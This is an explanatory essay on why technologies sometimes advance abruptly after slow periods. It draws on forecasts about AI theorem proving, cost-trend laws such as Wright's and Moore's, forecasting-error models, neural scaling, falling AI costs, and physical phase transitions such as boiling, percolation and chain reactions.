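# Sudden and Gradual Progress in Technology: Why a Slow Field Can Advance Abruptly, and Whether It Can Be Foreseen

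## Buzzard's question about computers and mathematics

Technological progress can be gradual or sudden. Some technologies improve by a similar amount or percentage each year, so planners can predict their progress fairly well from past trends. Others improve little for years, or seem to, and then advance so far in a short time that even specialists are surprised. Economists and historians of technology study both patterns through long records of cost and performance. Sudden progress is popularly called a "phase change", a term from physics, and many recent examples come from artificial intelligence (AI).

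Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, described the sudden pattern in a lecture at the University of Pittsburgh in January 2020. His slides, *The future of mathematics?* (2020), began with chess and Go, where computers had already overtaken people. He then cited a forecast by Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, that in ten years computers would be better than humans at finding proofs of theorems. Buzzard's own forecast was more modest. He thought that in ten years computers would be helping some mathematicians with tedious lemmas (small intermediate results on the way to a theorem) at the level of an early PhD student. He said that which areas of mathematics benefited would depend on who got involved.

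Buzzard wrote that AI is usually not very good at first, and "then all of a sudden it will get really good". He added that nobody knew when this would happen in mathematics, but that it would happen sooner if more people joined in.

Another version of the remark, in *What is the future of mathematics?*, contains the words "phase transition". This is an English text of the talk that has evidently been translated into another language and back. In the 29 original slides, Buzzard wrote only "all of a sudden" at that point, and he used neither "phase transition" nor "phase change" anywhere. The wording matters because a phase transition in physics is a particular kind of event with a particular kind of cause, and Buzzard had not committed himself to any cause.

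The lecture was mainly about proof assistants, programs in which people write definitions, theorem statements and proofs in a formal language, and which check that every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura wrote at Microsoft Research, is one of more than twenty. It flags any step that is wrong or missing, and it can also fill in some routine steps. In *When will computers prove theorems?*, Buzzard (2020) gave the example of expanding (a + b)³, which seems to need at least 30 lines when proved straight from the axioms but takes a single Lean command. Finding a proof of a theorem nobody has proved before is much harder, and the two forecasts differed over how soon computers would be able to do it.

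### What the two forecasts rested on

Szegedy made the forecast to Buzzard in April 2019, around the time of a conference on AI and theorem proving. Buzzard described the conversation that month on a forum for Lean users, in a thread called *AITP* that Commelin had opened in 2018. According to Buzzard, Szegedy compared the problem to computer vision, which everyone had said was completely impossible twenty years earlier, and now there were self-driving cars. Not everyone at the meeting believed the forecast. Reid Barton, another contributor to the thread, had heard similar claims and did not know whether to give more weight to AI researchers' greater knowledge of AI or to Barton's own greater knowledge of mathematics. Buzzard felt much the same.

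The analogy is weak evidence for a date. It is one case, picked because the sceptics were wrong, and it leaves out the fields where they were right. It does show that experts can misjudge how hard their subject is for machines.

Szegedy (2019) also made a more detailed argument in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*. He predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning "in the next decade", and that the best route was through mathematics. His central idea was autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical prose into a language that a proof assistant can check. People can do this translation by hand, but very slowly. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took more than 20 person-years.

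Szegedy proposed to build a translator and a theorem prover that would train each other. A better prover can fill larger gaps in an informal argument, so more of the translated text passes the check. That text becomes training data that improves both the translator and the prover, and the cycle repeats. Szegedy expected human or superhuman problem-solving to follow "very soon" after a working system of this kind.

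He also listed ways in which the plan could fail:

- The initial translator might be too weak to start the cycle at all.
- A loose filter might let mistranslations into the training data, so that each round made the translations worse.
- The system might pile up incorrect statements that it could never verify, and stall.
- It might master one area of mathematics and never manage to cross into the next.

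The risk of a weak start could help explain why progress might come "all of a sudden", as Buzzard put it. If the cycle needs a translator of a certain quality, years of work on translators could produce almost no new theorems, and then a small further improvement could produce a great many. Someone who counted only theorems would miss the earlier progress and see a sudden advance.

Buzzard based his forecast on the state of the tools. In *The future of mathematics?*, a talk at Microsoft Research in September 2019, Buzzard (2019) said it was clear to him that programs such as Lean would one day help mathematicians search the literature and prove theorems, but only possible that they would do research semi-autonomously or replace research mathematicians. The proof assistant Coq dated from 1989, yet thirty years later a modern mathematician would still very probably find that no available program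 could express even the statements they were working on. When Buzzard's colleagues asked whether the software could tell them anything new, the answer was "Not yet". He believed that a team with 100 million dollars and ten years could formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that no "proper mathematician" would care, since the community already accepted the proof.

The two dates reflected a disagreement about the bottleneck. Buzzard thought people would have to teach Lean hundreds or perhaps thousands of advanced definitions, and that advances in natural language processing would not do it for them. He added in the April 2020 essay that computers could not start to read papers written by humans without an "extraordinary breakthrough" in machine learning, which Szegedy was proposing to make.

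If people must enter the definitions by hand, progress depends on how many people do it and how fast they work, so more people would bring the change sooner, as Buzzard said. Lean's mathematics library, which volunteers and researchers began in 2017, had nearly a quarter of a million lines by April 2020, and a formal proof was about four times as long as the same proof on paper. If machines can learn to read mathematics, the number of people matters much less and the pace could change abruptly.

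AI systems have since settled well-known open problems, including the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, whose disproof The Algorithmic Bridge described in *The Month AI Conquered Math*. Listeners in Pittsburgh did not have this evidence at the time.

### Terms for sudden progress

"All of a sudden" can describe several different events, and it helps to have separate names for them.

A *metric* is a quantity that people use to measure progress in a field, such as cost per watt, a chess rating or the share of problems solved. The choice of metric can decide whether a field looks slow. In October 2018 Commelin relayed a report from Josef Urban, a researcher in automated reasoning, that Urban's machine-learning system could now prove about 50% of the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant. Buzzard's colleagues cared instead about new theorems, and by that metric computers were at zero.

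At the 2019 conference, speakers would report that a system had trained on 70% of a set of theorems and then solved 56% of the rest. Buzzard found such percentages baffling. He wanted to know which theorems the system had solved, and whether they were exactly the ones with two-line proofs or trivial corollaries of theorems in the training set. The share of problems solved can rise for years on easy cases alone, and it can stay flat while a system gets closer to solving the hard ones.

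A *trend* is the regular path of a metric over time. It is usually a straight line, either on an ordinary scale, where the metric gains the same amount each year, or on a logarithmic scale, where it gains the same percentage. Suppose that some metric stands at 10 in year 1 and rises by 1 a year. By year 4 it has reached 13, and the trend points to 14 and 15 for the next two years. Here are three ways in which the story might go on:

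| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 25 | 26 |
| Change of slope | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 23 |
| Threshold effect, if only values above 13 are useful | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

A *jump* is a single step far above the trend. Its size is best measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, so that fields with different units can be compared. In the top row, the metric reaches 25 in year 5. At the old rate it would have done so in year 16, so the jump is worth 11 years. Afterwards the metric gains 1 a year again and stays 11 years ahead of the old trend.

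A *change of slope* is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. In the middle row, the metric starts to gain 5 a year. It is 4 years ahead of the old trend in year 5 and 8 years ahead in year 6, and the lead keeps growing. In year 5 the metric reaches only 18, compared with 25 after the jump. But if both rows continue in the same way, the changed slope is ahead by year 7, at 28 to 27, and by year 10 it leads 43 to 30. A jump and a change of slope can also occur together, when a new method brings an immediate gain and then faster progress.

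With a *threshold effect*, the metric keeps improving at its usual rate, but the result changes suddenly because it depends on the metric passing a certain level. For example, a program that suggests proofs of lemmas might be wrong so often that checking its suggestions takes longer than doing the work by hand. It could get a little more accurate every year until, one year, it starts to save time. People who had ignored it until then would say that it had suddenly become good.

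A *phase transition*, in the strict sense, is an abrupt change in the state of a whole system when some condition passes a critical value. For example, water freezes when its temperature falls below a certain point. Physicists call the varying condition, here temperature, the *control parameter*. The *order parameter* is the quantity that shows which state the system is in. The definition also applies outside physics. In a network that gains links at random, the control parameter is the number of links and the order parameter is the share of the network in its largest connected piece.

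The table has no row for a phase transition because a series of measurements cannot establish one. The figures 10, 11, 12, 13, 25, 26 might come from a system that has passed a critical point or from one clever invention, and an observer has to know what produced them to tell which. In everyday use, "phase change" covers all of these cases and any other sudden advance after a slow period, and Buzzard's description of AI fits every one of them.

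### What a forecaster could see in advance

The three rows of the table are identical up to year 4, so a forecaster in that year cannot tell from the numbers 10, 11, 12 and 13 alone which row they belong to. The forecaster needs another kind of evidence, and which kind depends on the change that is coming.

A threshold effect is the easiest to foresee because the metric is already moving, and the forecaster only has to extend the trend and find out what level people need. But the forecaster can badly misjudge that level. If useful values began above 30 instead of above 13, the same steady trend would not reach one until year 22.

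Signs of a change of slope would appear in whatever sets the rate of progress, which might be the number of people in the field, their money, or tools that speed up the research. Buzzard's remark about more people is a claim of this sort, and anyone could have checked its premise by counting Lean users from year to year. Szegedy's cycle suggests checking whether the output of one version of the system makes the next version noticeably better.

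A jump may not show in the metric before it happens, but there may be signs elsewhere. For instance, a technology may have most of its parts in place and lack a single component that several groups are trying to build. There may also be *hidden progress*, which is improvement that the usual metric misses but a finer one detects. Buzzard was in effect asking for a finer metric when he asked which theorems a system had solved. To predict a phase transition, a forecaster would want to know the control parameter and how close it is to the critical value. If those are unknown, some systems still give an *early-warning signal* by fluctuating in a characteristic way as they approach the critical point.

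Mistaking one kind for another leads to wrong conclusions. A planner who sees the metric go from 13 to 18 and takes it for a modest jump will expect 19 the next year but get 23. Someone who mistakes a threshold effect for a jump will conclude that nobody could have seen the change coming, when extending a straight line on a graph would have predicted it.

The same goes for Buzzard's "nobody has a clue", which was probably a fair report of what people knew in January 2020. But whether anyone could have known more depends on which kind of change mathematics was heading for. What could an observer have measured beforehand to tell which kind it would be?

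## Gradual progress that can be extrapolated

To recognise a sudden advance, an observer first needs to know how fast a technology normally progresses and how much that varies from year to year. Many technologies have price records long enough to show this. In 1956 solar modules cost $256 for each watt they could generate in full sunlight, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 the price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, to $0.82, with an average decline of roughly 10% a year since 1980. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares this record with those of coal and nuclear power. The price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, while nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. Technologies progress at very different rates, but each tends to keep the same rate for a long time.

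If all progress were gradual and could be extrapolated, there would be little reason to expect phase changes. People would be surprised by a technology's progress only if they hadn't looked at its past trend.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40% a year. Researchers now use *Moore's law* more broadly to mean that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year.

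Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. According to *Wright's law*, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production (the total made so far by all producers) doubles. The formula is cost = B × x^(−w), where x is cumulative production, B is a constant and w measures how steeply the cost falls. If the cost falls by 20% per doubling, w is about 0.32, and ten doublings reduce the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original.

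Ten doublings also mean that cumulative production has grown about a thousandfold, so it matters how quickly an industry expands. Suppose a factory makes the same number of units every year. Its cumulative production doubles by the end of year 2, and again by the end of years 4, 8 and 16, so its costs fall more and more slowly. But if output grows by a constant percentage each year, the doublings come at regular intervals, and the cost also falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law and Moore's law then give the same curve, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. For example, if production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year.

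The two laws still differ on whether people can speed up progress. Under Moore's law progress depends only on time, whereas under Wright's law people learn by making things, so they can speed up progress by making more of them. If production in the example began to double every year, costs would fall by 20% a year under Wright's law but still by 7% under Moore's law. Buzzard's view that computers would get good at mathematics sooner if more people joined in is more like Wright's law.

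### Tests against past prices

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six laws of this kind on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology, they had between 10 and 39 years of data on production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. They tested the laws by *hindcasting*, which meant fitting each law to the data up to a past year, forecasting the costs in later years and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for other starting years.

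Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law based only on economies of scale, in which cost depended on the current year's output, did worse over short periods. Nagy and colleagues had to drop a law that combined Moore's and Wright's. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts had large and erratic errors, because a formula with more adjustable constants can fit random variation in the data along with the trend.

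The narrow lead of Wright's law is less useful to a forecaster than it seems, because the test gave the law the actual cumulative production in each later year, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The data also could not properly separate the two laws, since production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

Forecasting error varied about ten times more between technologies than between the laws. It also grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data through 2009 to forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is 4 times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times for 2030.

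### How quickly a forecast loses its value

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how large such errors should be, given the length of the record and how far ahead the forecast reaches. They modelled progress as a *random walk with drift*:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift μ is the average yearly change, and it is negative when the cost is falling. The last term, nₜ, is that year's random shock, which has a typical size of K.

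People usually extrapolate by drawing a straight line through all the data and treating departures from it as temporary. If prices are high one year, they still forecast a return to the line. In a random walk, the shock is permanent, and the next year's change starts from the new price. Each shock is therefore a very small jump, because it permanently changes the level but not the slope.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the latest cost and added τ times the average yearly change over the last m years. The forecast can miss for two reasons. Future shocks pile up, and the measured average may differ from the true drift. The expected squared error, in units of K², is

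(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the second bracket comes from the future shocks. The τ²/m comes from the uncertain drift, because a small error in the slope grows with every year of the forecast. The fraction in front corrects for the fact that K is also an estimate, and it matters only when the record is short. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's shock:

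| Yearly changes on record | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

A forecast for 10 years ahead based on only five yearly changes is less accurate than a forecast for 20 years ahead based on 33.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They based each hindcast on only five yearly changes so that they could make as many as possible. This gave them 8,212 hindcasts, of which 6,391 reached no more than 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This was because good years tended to follow good years and bad years tended to follow bad ones, so the shocks cancelled out more slowly than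 independent ones would. When Farmer and Lafond added this carry-over to the model, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at nearly every horizon.

Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar modules from 33 yearly changes. The drift was −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year, and K was 0.15. At that rate, the price falls from $0.82 in 2013 to about $0.15 in 2030. With the carry-over included, the typical error over 17 years is a factor of about 2.8 in either direction, and two standard deviations span about $0.02 to $1.18. They put the chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%. Without the carry-over, the same figures give about 1%.

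The model also helps to show how large a departure from the trend must be to count as unusual. Across the 53 technologies, K was on average about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. For a technology that improves by 10% a year, the typical shock is therefore just under 0.10, or about one year's progress. A sudden jump of one or two years' progress may thus be ordinary variation, but a jump of ten years' progress would be about ten times the typical shock.

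The usual alternative to extending a trend is to ask experts, who have sometimes forecast badly. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had done poorly at picking breakthrough technologies, and suggested that watching for products with rapid, sustained improvement might work better. Farmer and Lafond thought that forecasters should use both trends and experts, since an expert may know something that is not yet in the data.

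### Why the trends are smooth

Progress that depends on inventions can be regular even though each invention happens on a particular day, partly because a breakthrough in one of many components has little effect on the whole. If a product has a hundred components of equal cost, halving the cost of one lowers the total by only 0.5%. If a single component makes up half the cost, halving its cost lowers the total by 25%. Independent surprises also partly cancel out, so the sum of a hundred equal and independent improvements varies, relative to its size, only a tenth as much as one of them does.

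Uneven advances can also add up to steady progress over time. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the steady progress of computer chips as the sum of many S-shaped curves, one for each innovation. Each method typically improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. As long as new methods arrive while older ones are levelling off, the total keeps rising at about the same rate.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) offers an explanation for why technological performance should rise exponentially. Inventors make new designs by combining existing ideas, and each success adds to the stock of ideas that others can combine. Progress is slow and halting while there are few ideas and becomes exponential as they accumulate. In this model, the rate of progress depends mainly on the technology itself, such as how strongly its components interact, and the level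 of effort is unimportant. This conflicts with the usual reading of Wright's law, in which effort drives progress. The price records cannot show which view is right, because production, and presumably effort with it, has nearly always grown at a steady rate.

Steady effort helps produce smooth trends, and chip companies reinforced that effort by using Moore's law as a shared target when planning research and development. A firm that expects its competitors' chips to double in density in two years has a strong reason to be ready by then, but little reason to spend heavily to get there much earlier. Such a trend is partly an agreement among companies, and it could break if they stopped believing in it or could no longer afford it.

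### Small jumps inside a smooth total

Machine learning is a well-studied case of smooth overall progress that may consist of abrupt changes. Researchers train a language model, a neural network that predicts text, by adjusting its parameters to reduce its prediction error, called the *loss*. As models get larger and are trained on more text, the loss falls along a regular curve known as a *scaling law*. Yet some individual abilities seem to be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

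*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for both facts. It assumes that a network learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called *quanta*, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. It also assumes that the probability of needing the kth skill in this order follows a power law, proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

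A network that has learned the first n skills still makes avoidable errors wherever it needs a later one. The probabilities of all the later skills add up to a total roughly proportional to n^−α, so the avoidable loss shrinks at that rate. This is the same form as Wright's law, with learned skills in place of cumulative production. If α is 0.4, each doubling of the number of learned skills removes about 24% of the avoidable loss. If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, the avoidable loss follows the same curve as the network grows.

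The curve looks smooth because the later jumps are tiny. When α is 0.4, the thousandth skill is needed about 16,000 times less often than the first, so learning it barely changes the average.

Michaud and colleagues first checked that this could happen by building an artificial problem from 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, the network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. They trained networks of 10 to 500 neurons and varied the amount of data. Each task had a rough network size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded, but the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly as the networks grew.

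The evidence from real language models was weaker. In the Pythia family of models, the loss on some words dropped sharply at one model size, but on most words it improved at several sizes. That would be expected if predicting most words takes many skills, but also if learning is simply gradual. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also tried to identify the skills of a small model and measure how quickly the frequency of those skills declined. The measured slope was −1.24 and the theory predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this was a loose test.

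Later work supports the existence of hidden jumps and has corrected other parts of the 2023 model. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) sorted examples into groups whose loss changed in similar ways during training, and found frequent breakthroughs that the average loss had hidden. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked how nine language models performed on 91 simple tasks during training. The models reached a fixed accuracy on these tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. Combined tasks, such as turning "write" into "WRITING", mostly came after their simpler components. So skills depend on one another, whereas the 2023 model treated them as independent.

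*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts how the loss falls as networks grow, but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) nonetheless used the model to derive a scaling law for when training text is scarce, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapted it to explain why one type of network makes better use of its training than another.

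A reliable trend in a total may not predict any of its parts. A forecaster could predict next year's loss almost exactly and have no idea which abilities would come with it. Michaud and colleagues suggested that one might predict when a skill will appear by estimating how often it helps to predict the training text, but that requires knowing in advance what the skill is and where it would be useful.

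### The falling cost of AI

AI has also produced one of the steepest cost trends on record. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of the lowest cost at which any model could reach a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, and slightly faster in mathematics.

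By comparison, the price of DNA sequencing fell by a factor of 1.84 a year between 2001 and 2025, and that of computing by a factor of 1.51 a year between 1940 and 2001, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study. Roodman and Bye described AI costs as falling four times faster than DNA sequencing costs because they compared slopes on a logarithmic scale, where a fall by a factor of 13 a year is about four times as steep as one by a factor of 1.84.

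For any given level of performance, the cost fell fastest at first, by about 66% a quarter, and the decline slowed to 32% a quarter two years later. As a possible explanation, Roodman and Bye suggested that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, or 725 times less. At a steady factor of 13 a year, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. Forecasts that extrapolate from this fast early phase would therefore be far too optimistic.

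Other ways of measuring the price give much slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated that list prices per unit of text, adjusted for capability, fell by only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu averaged these prices over the whole market, while Epoch AI followed the cheapest model that could do the job and counted how much text it had to process. A customer who always switches to the cheapest such model would see a decline closer to Epoch AI's.

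Zhu also found that the decline came in steps. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall at all between January and July 2026. The steps came when companies released new models, since the prices of existing ones hardly changed. The fall looks steady in yearly figures, but someone looking at monthly figures might mistake the flat period in 2026 for the end of the trend.

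### When the trend is a poor guide

The evidence for regular progress comes mainly from technologies with good records, and these may be the ones that progressed regularly. Nagy and colleagues used all the data they could find that covered at least ten years without a gap and measured output in the same unit throughout. These conditions excluded technologies that failed early or changed so much that the old unit no longer made sense. Most of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond are industrial chemicals, which companies already knew how to make and were learning to make more cheaply. A field where nobody yet knows how to do the main task, such as getting computers to prove new theorems in 2020, may behave differently.

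Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because they had not clearly improved. They could see this from the complete records, but a forecaster halfway through might not have known which technologies to leave out. Their results are therefore better evidence that an improving technology will keep improving than that a new technology will start to improve. They repeated the analysis with random halves of the 53 technologies and got much the same result, but this cannot correct for technologies missing from the set.

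Even a real trend can run into limits. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and the price of coal has no downward trend. Unless plants burn coal more efficiently, the cost of their electricity could fall by at most a factor of 2.5, even if everything but the fuel were free. Typical plants turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Doubling that share would be a remarkable achievement, whereas solar modules improve by a factor of two in about seven and a half years.

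However, a limit on one design need not stop the whole technology. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's GB300 chip does about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016. Information technology as a whole has also improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Nagy and colleagues thought Moore's law might be a good approximation only over short ones.

The error formula's most serious weakness for predicting sudden change is that it assumes a fixed drift and a fixed typical shock. The τ²/m term accounts for error in measuring the drift, but not for a drift that changes after the forecast. Farmer and Lafond knew that trends sometimes break, and the breaks in their data contributed to the errors they measured, but they concluded that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Longer records also improved their forecasts, as one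 would expect if the drift had usually stayed the same. But an average over many technologies cannot show whether a particular technology's trend is about to change.

AI has had a break of this kind. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the highest score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecast of 6 points a year would have been 16 points too low after two years, which is nearly three years of progress at the slower rate. After one year it would have been only 8 points too low, or little more than a year's progress. In most of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, a lead of that size would have looked like an ordinary good year.

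## Phase transitions in the strict sense, and feedback that can cause them

The trend in AI capabilities broke in 2024 because companies introduced a new method. A trend can also break without a new method, when a system passes a critical point and starts to behave differently. Physicists understand such changes best in matter, and the most familiar example is water boiling.

### Boiling water

Suppose a 1-kilowatt heater warms a kilogram of water at normal air pressure, and no heat escapes. The water goes from 20 °C to 100 °C in about five and a half minutes. It then stays at 100 °C for nearly 38 minutes while it turns to steam, so a thermometer alone would not show the change.

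When water boils, the control parameter is temperature and the order parameter is density. At 100 °C liquid water is about 1,600 times as dense as steam, with no stable state in between. The same laws of physics apply on both sides of the boiling point. Molecules attract one another and move at every temperature, but below 100 °C the attraction holds most of them together, and above it their motion keeps them apart.

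Physicists call a transition *abrupt* when the order parameter changes in a single step, as it does here. In a *continuous* transition, it changes without a step. Hot iron, for example, has no magnetism of its own, but when it cools below about 770 °C, magnetism appears and grows from zero. On a plot of the order parameter against the control parameter, an abrupt transition looks like a jump, while a continuous one looks more like a change of slope.

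The same substance can change abruptly or gradually, depending on the pressure. As the pressure rises, boiling water becomes less dense and its steam becomes denser, so the jump in density between them shrinks. The jump disappears at 374 °C and about 220 times normal air pressure. Above that pressure, heated water changes gradually from something like a liquid to something like a gas, with no phase transition.

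### A network that gains links at random

Around 1960 the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked out what happens when a network gains links at random. For example, a network might start as a million separate nodes and keep gaining links between random pairs. The average number of links per node is c, and the share of nodes in the largest connected piece is S.

A node lies outside the largest piece only if none of its links leads there. It has c links on average, and each leads to the largest piece with probability S, so the average number that do is cS. When links fall at random, the chance of having none is e^(−cS). This must equal the share of nodes outside, 1 − S, which gives

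S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation, and it is the only solution up to c = 1. Above c = 1 there is also a positive solution, and that is the one that describes the network.

| Average links per node (c) | Total links among a million nodes | Share in the largest piece (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450,000 | about 0 |
| 1.1 | 550,000 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 750,000 | 58% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 80% |

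The critical value is 1 because each new node reached by following links outwards from any starting node leads to c more on average. If c is below 1, the trail of links soon ends, but if c is above 1, it can keep branching until it covers a large part of the network.

This transition is continuous, because S starts from zero at c = 1. But an observer who measured the network only at c = 0.9 and c = 1.1 would see the largest piece grow from almost nothing to 18% of the nodes after a 22% increase in links, and might well call that a jump, though no single link would explain it.

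This is not a threshold effect either, because the metric itself, the connected share, changes course.

### Supercooled water

A system can also pass its critical value without any visible change. Small droplets of very pure water can stay liquid down to almost −40 °C, even though ice is more stable below 0 °C.

This is because freezing has to start with a small crystal. Forming a crystal of radius r releases energy in proportion to its volume, and so to r³, but making its surface takes energy in proportion to r². For small crystals, the surface takes more energy than freezing releases, so they melt again. Only crystals above a certain radius keep growing, and at −10 °C that radius is about five millionths of a millimetre. Molecules may take a very long time to form such a crystal by chance, but a speck of dust or ice can provide a starting point. Ice then spreads quickly, and the heat it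 releases warms the remaining water to 0 °C.

An observer with a thermometer could tell that this water was cold enough to freeze, but not when it would. The wait depends on a chance event, so two identical samples might freeze hours apart, and the statistical signals that precede some phase transitions would not help much in predicting the time.

### Chain reactions

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons. Some escape, and other materials absorb others. The average number that split another nucleus is the *multiplication factor*, k. After g generations, one neutron has become k^g neutrons on average.

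After 1,000 generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 if k is 0.99, but grow to about 21 billion if k is 1.01. So a 2% difference in k changes the result by a factor of nearly 500 million.

How sudden this looks depends on how long a generation lasts. A thousand generations take a tenth of a second if each lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, but a thousand years if each lasts a year. In a reactor, about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge late, often by several seconds. As long as k exceeds 1 by less than that share, the reaction needs the late neutrons to grow, so it grows slowly enough for operators to control.

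Enrico Fermi's team foresaw the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, by measuring how close the pile was to the critical point. Let k be the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. When k is below 1, each neutron from an outside source leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The team counted neutrons as it added layers of uranium and graphite, and extrapolated to the layer at which the total would grow without limit.

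Each layer raised k by a small amount, and the neutrons obeyed the same laws throughout. Continuous laws can therefore produce an abrupt outcome, and someone who knows the control parameter can sometimes predict when it will happen.

### Models of innovation with a critical point

A technological process meets the strict definition if it has many interacting parts or people, two clearly different states, and a measurable condition with a critical value that separates those states. A nuclear reactor qualifies, since physicists can measure k. The argument that innovation in general qualifies relies mostly on models.

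Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen (2005) built one such model in *A percolation model of innovation in complex technology spaces*. Percolation theory is the study of how connected paths form in a random material, such as the paths water takes through porous rock. In the model, possible designs are squares on a grid, where each column is a type of technology and higher squares perform better. Each square is feasible with probability q, and nobody knows in advance which ones are. Firms search at random near the best designs they have. A discovery becomes usable only when a chain of other discoveries connects it to the bottom row, which represents what people can already do.

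On a large grid of this kind, an unbroken path to the top exists only if q is above about 0.593. Below that value, progress eventually reaches a dead end. Most discoveries add little, but occasionally one connects a cluster of earlier discoveries that nobody could use, and performance jumps. The simulations produced many small innovations and a few enormous ones, especially when q was near the critical value. Firms that searched more widely were less likely to get stuck.

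However, q is fixed in this model, so a technology never crosses the critical value, which only separates technologies that can keep improving from those that cannot. The sudden advances come instead from clusters connecting, which can happen whether q is above or below the critical value.

Silverberg and Verspagen wanted to explain why innovations come in clusters and why a few are worth far more than the rest. In a 2007 study of patents, they found that financial returns were so unequal that the average might never settle as the sample grew, while citations were less unequal. These findings fit a model near its critical point, but many other processes also produce very unequal results, and nobody can observe q directly.

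In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Martin Weitzman compared inventors to plant breeders, who cross existing varieties to get new ones. In his model, some fraction of pairs of ideas yield useful new ideas, which inventors can then combine with all the others.

Suppose that inventors try each pair of ideas once and that 1% of pairs yield a new idea. If they have tried every pair among 50 ideas and somebody adds another, the 50 new pairs yield half an idea on average. The next round yields about a quarter of an idea, and the process stops at about 52 ideas. If they start with 150 ideas instead, one more yields 1.5 ideas in the first round and more than two in the second. The stock grows from 151 ideas to 172 after five rounds, about 800 after ten and more than 3,200 after eleven.

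The multiplication factor in this example is roughly the success rate times the number of ideas, so the critical stock is about 100. Unlike q, the stock can change over time. If a field slowly gained ideas from outside, little would happen until it had about 100 of them, and then a great deal would happen. This version does meet the strict definition.

In Weitzman's model, the number of pairs of ideas soon exceeds what people can test, and from then on progress depends on how much money and effort they spend on testing. Growth starts slowly and accelerates rapidly, but it can then settle at a steady rate instead of exploding.

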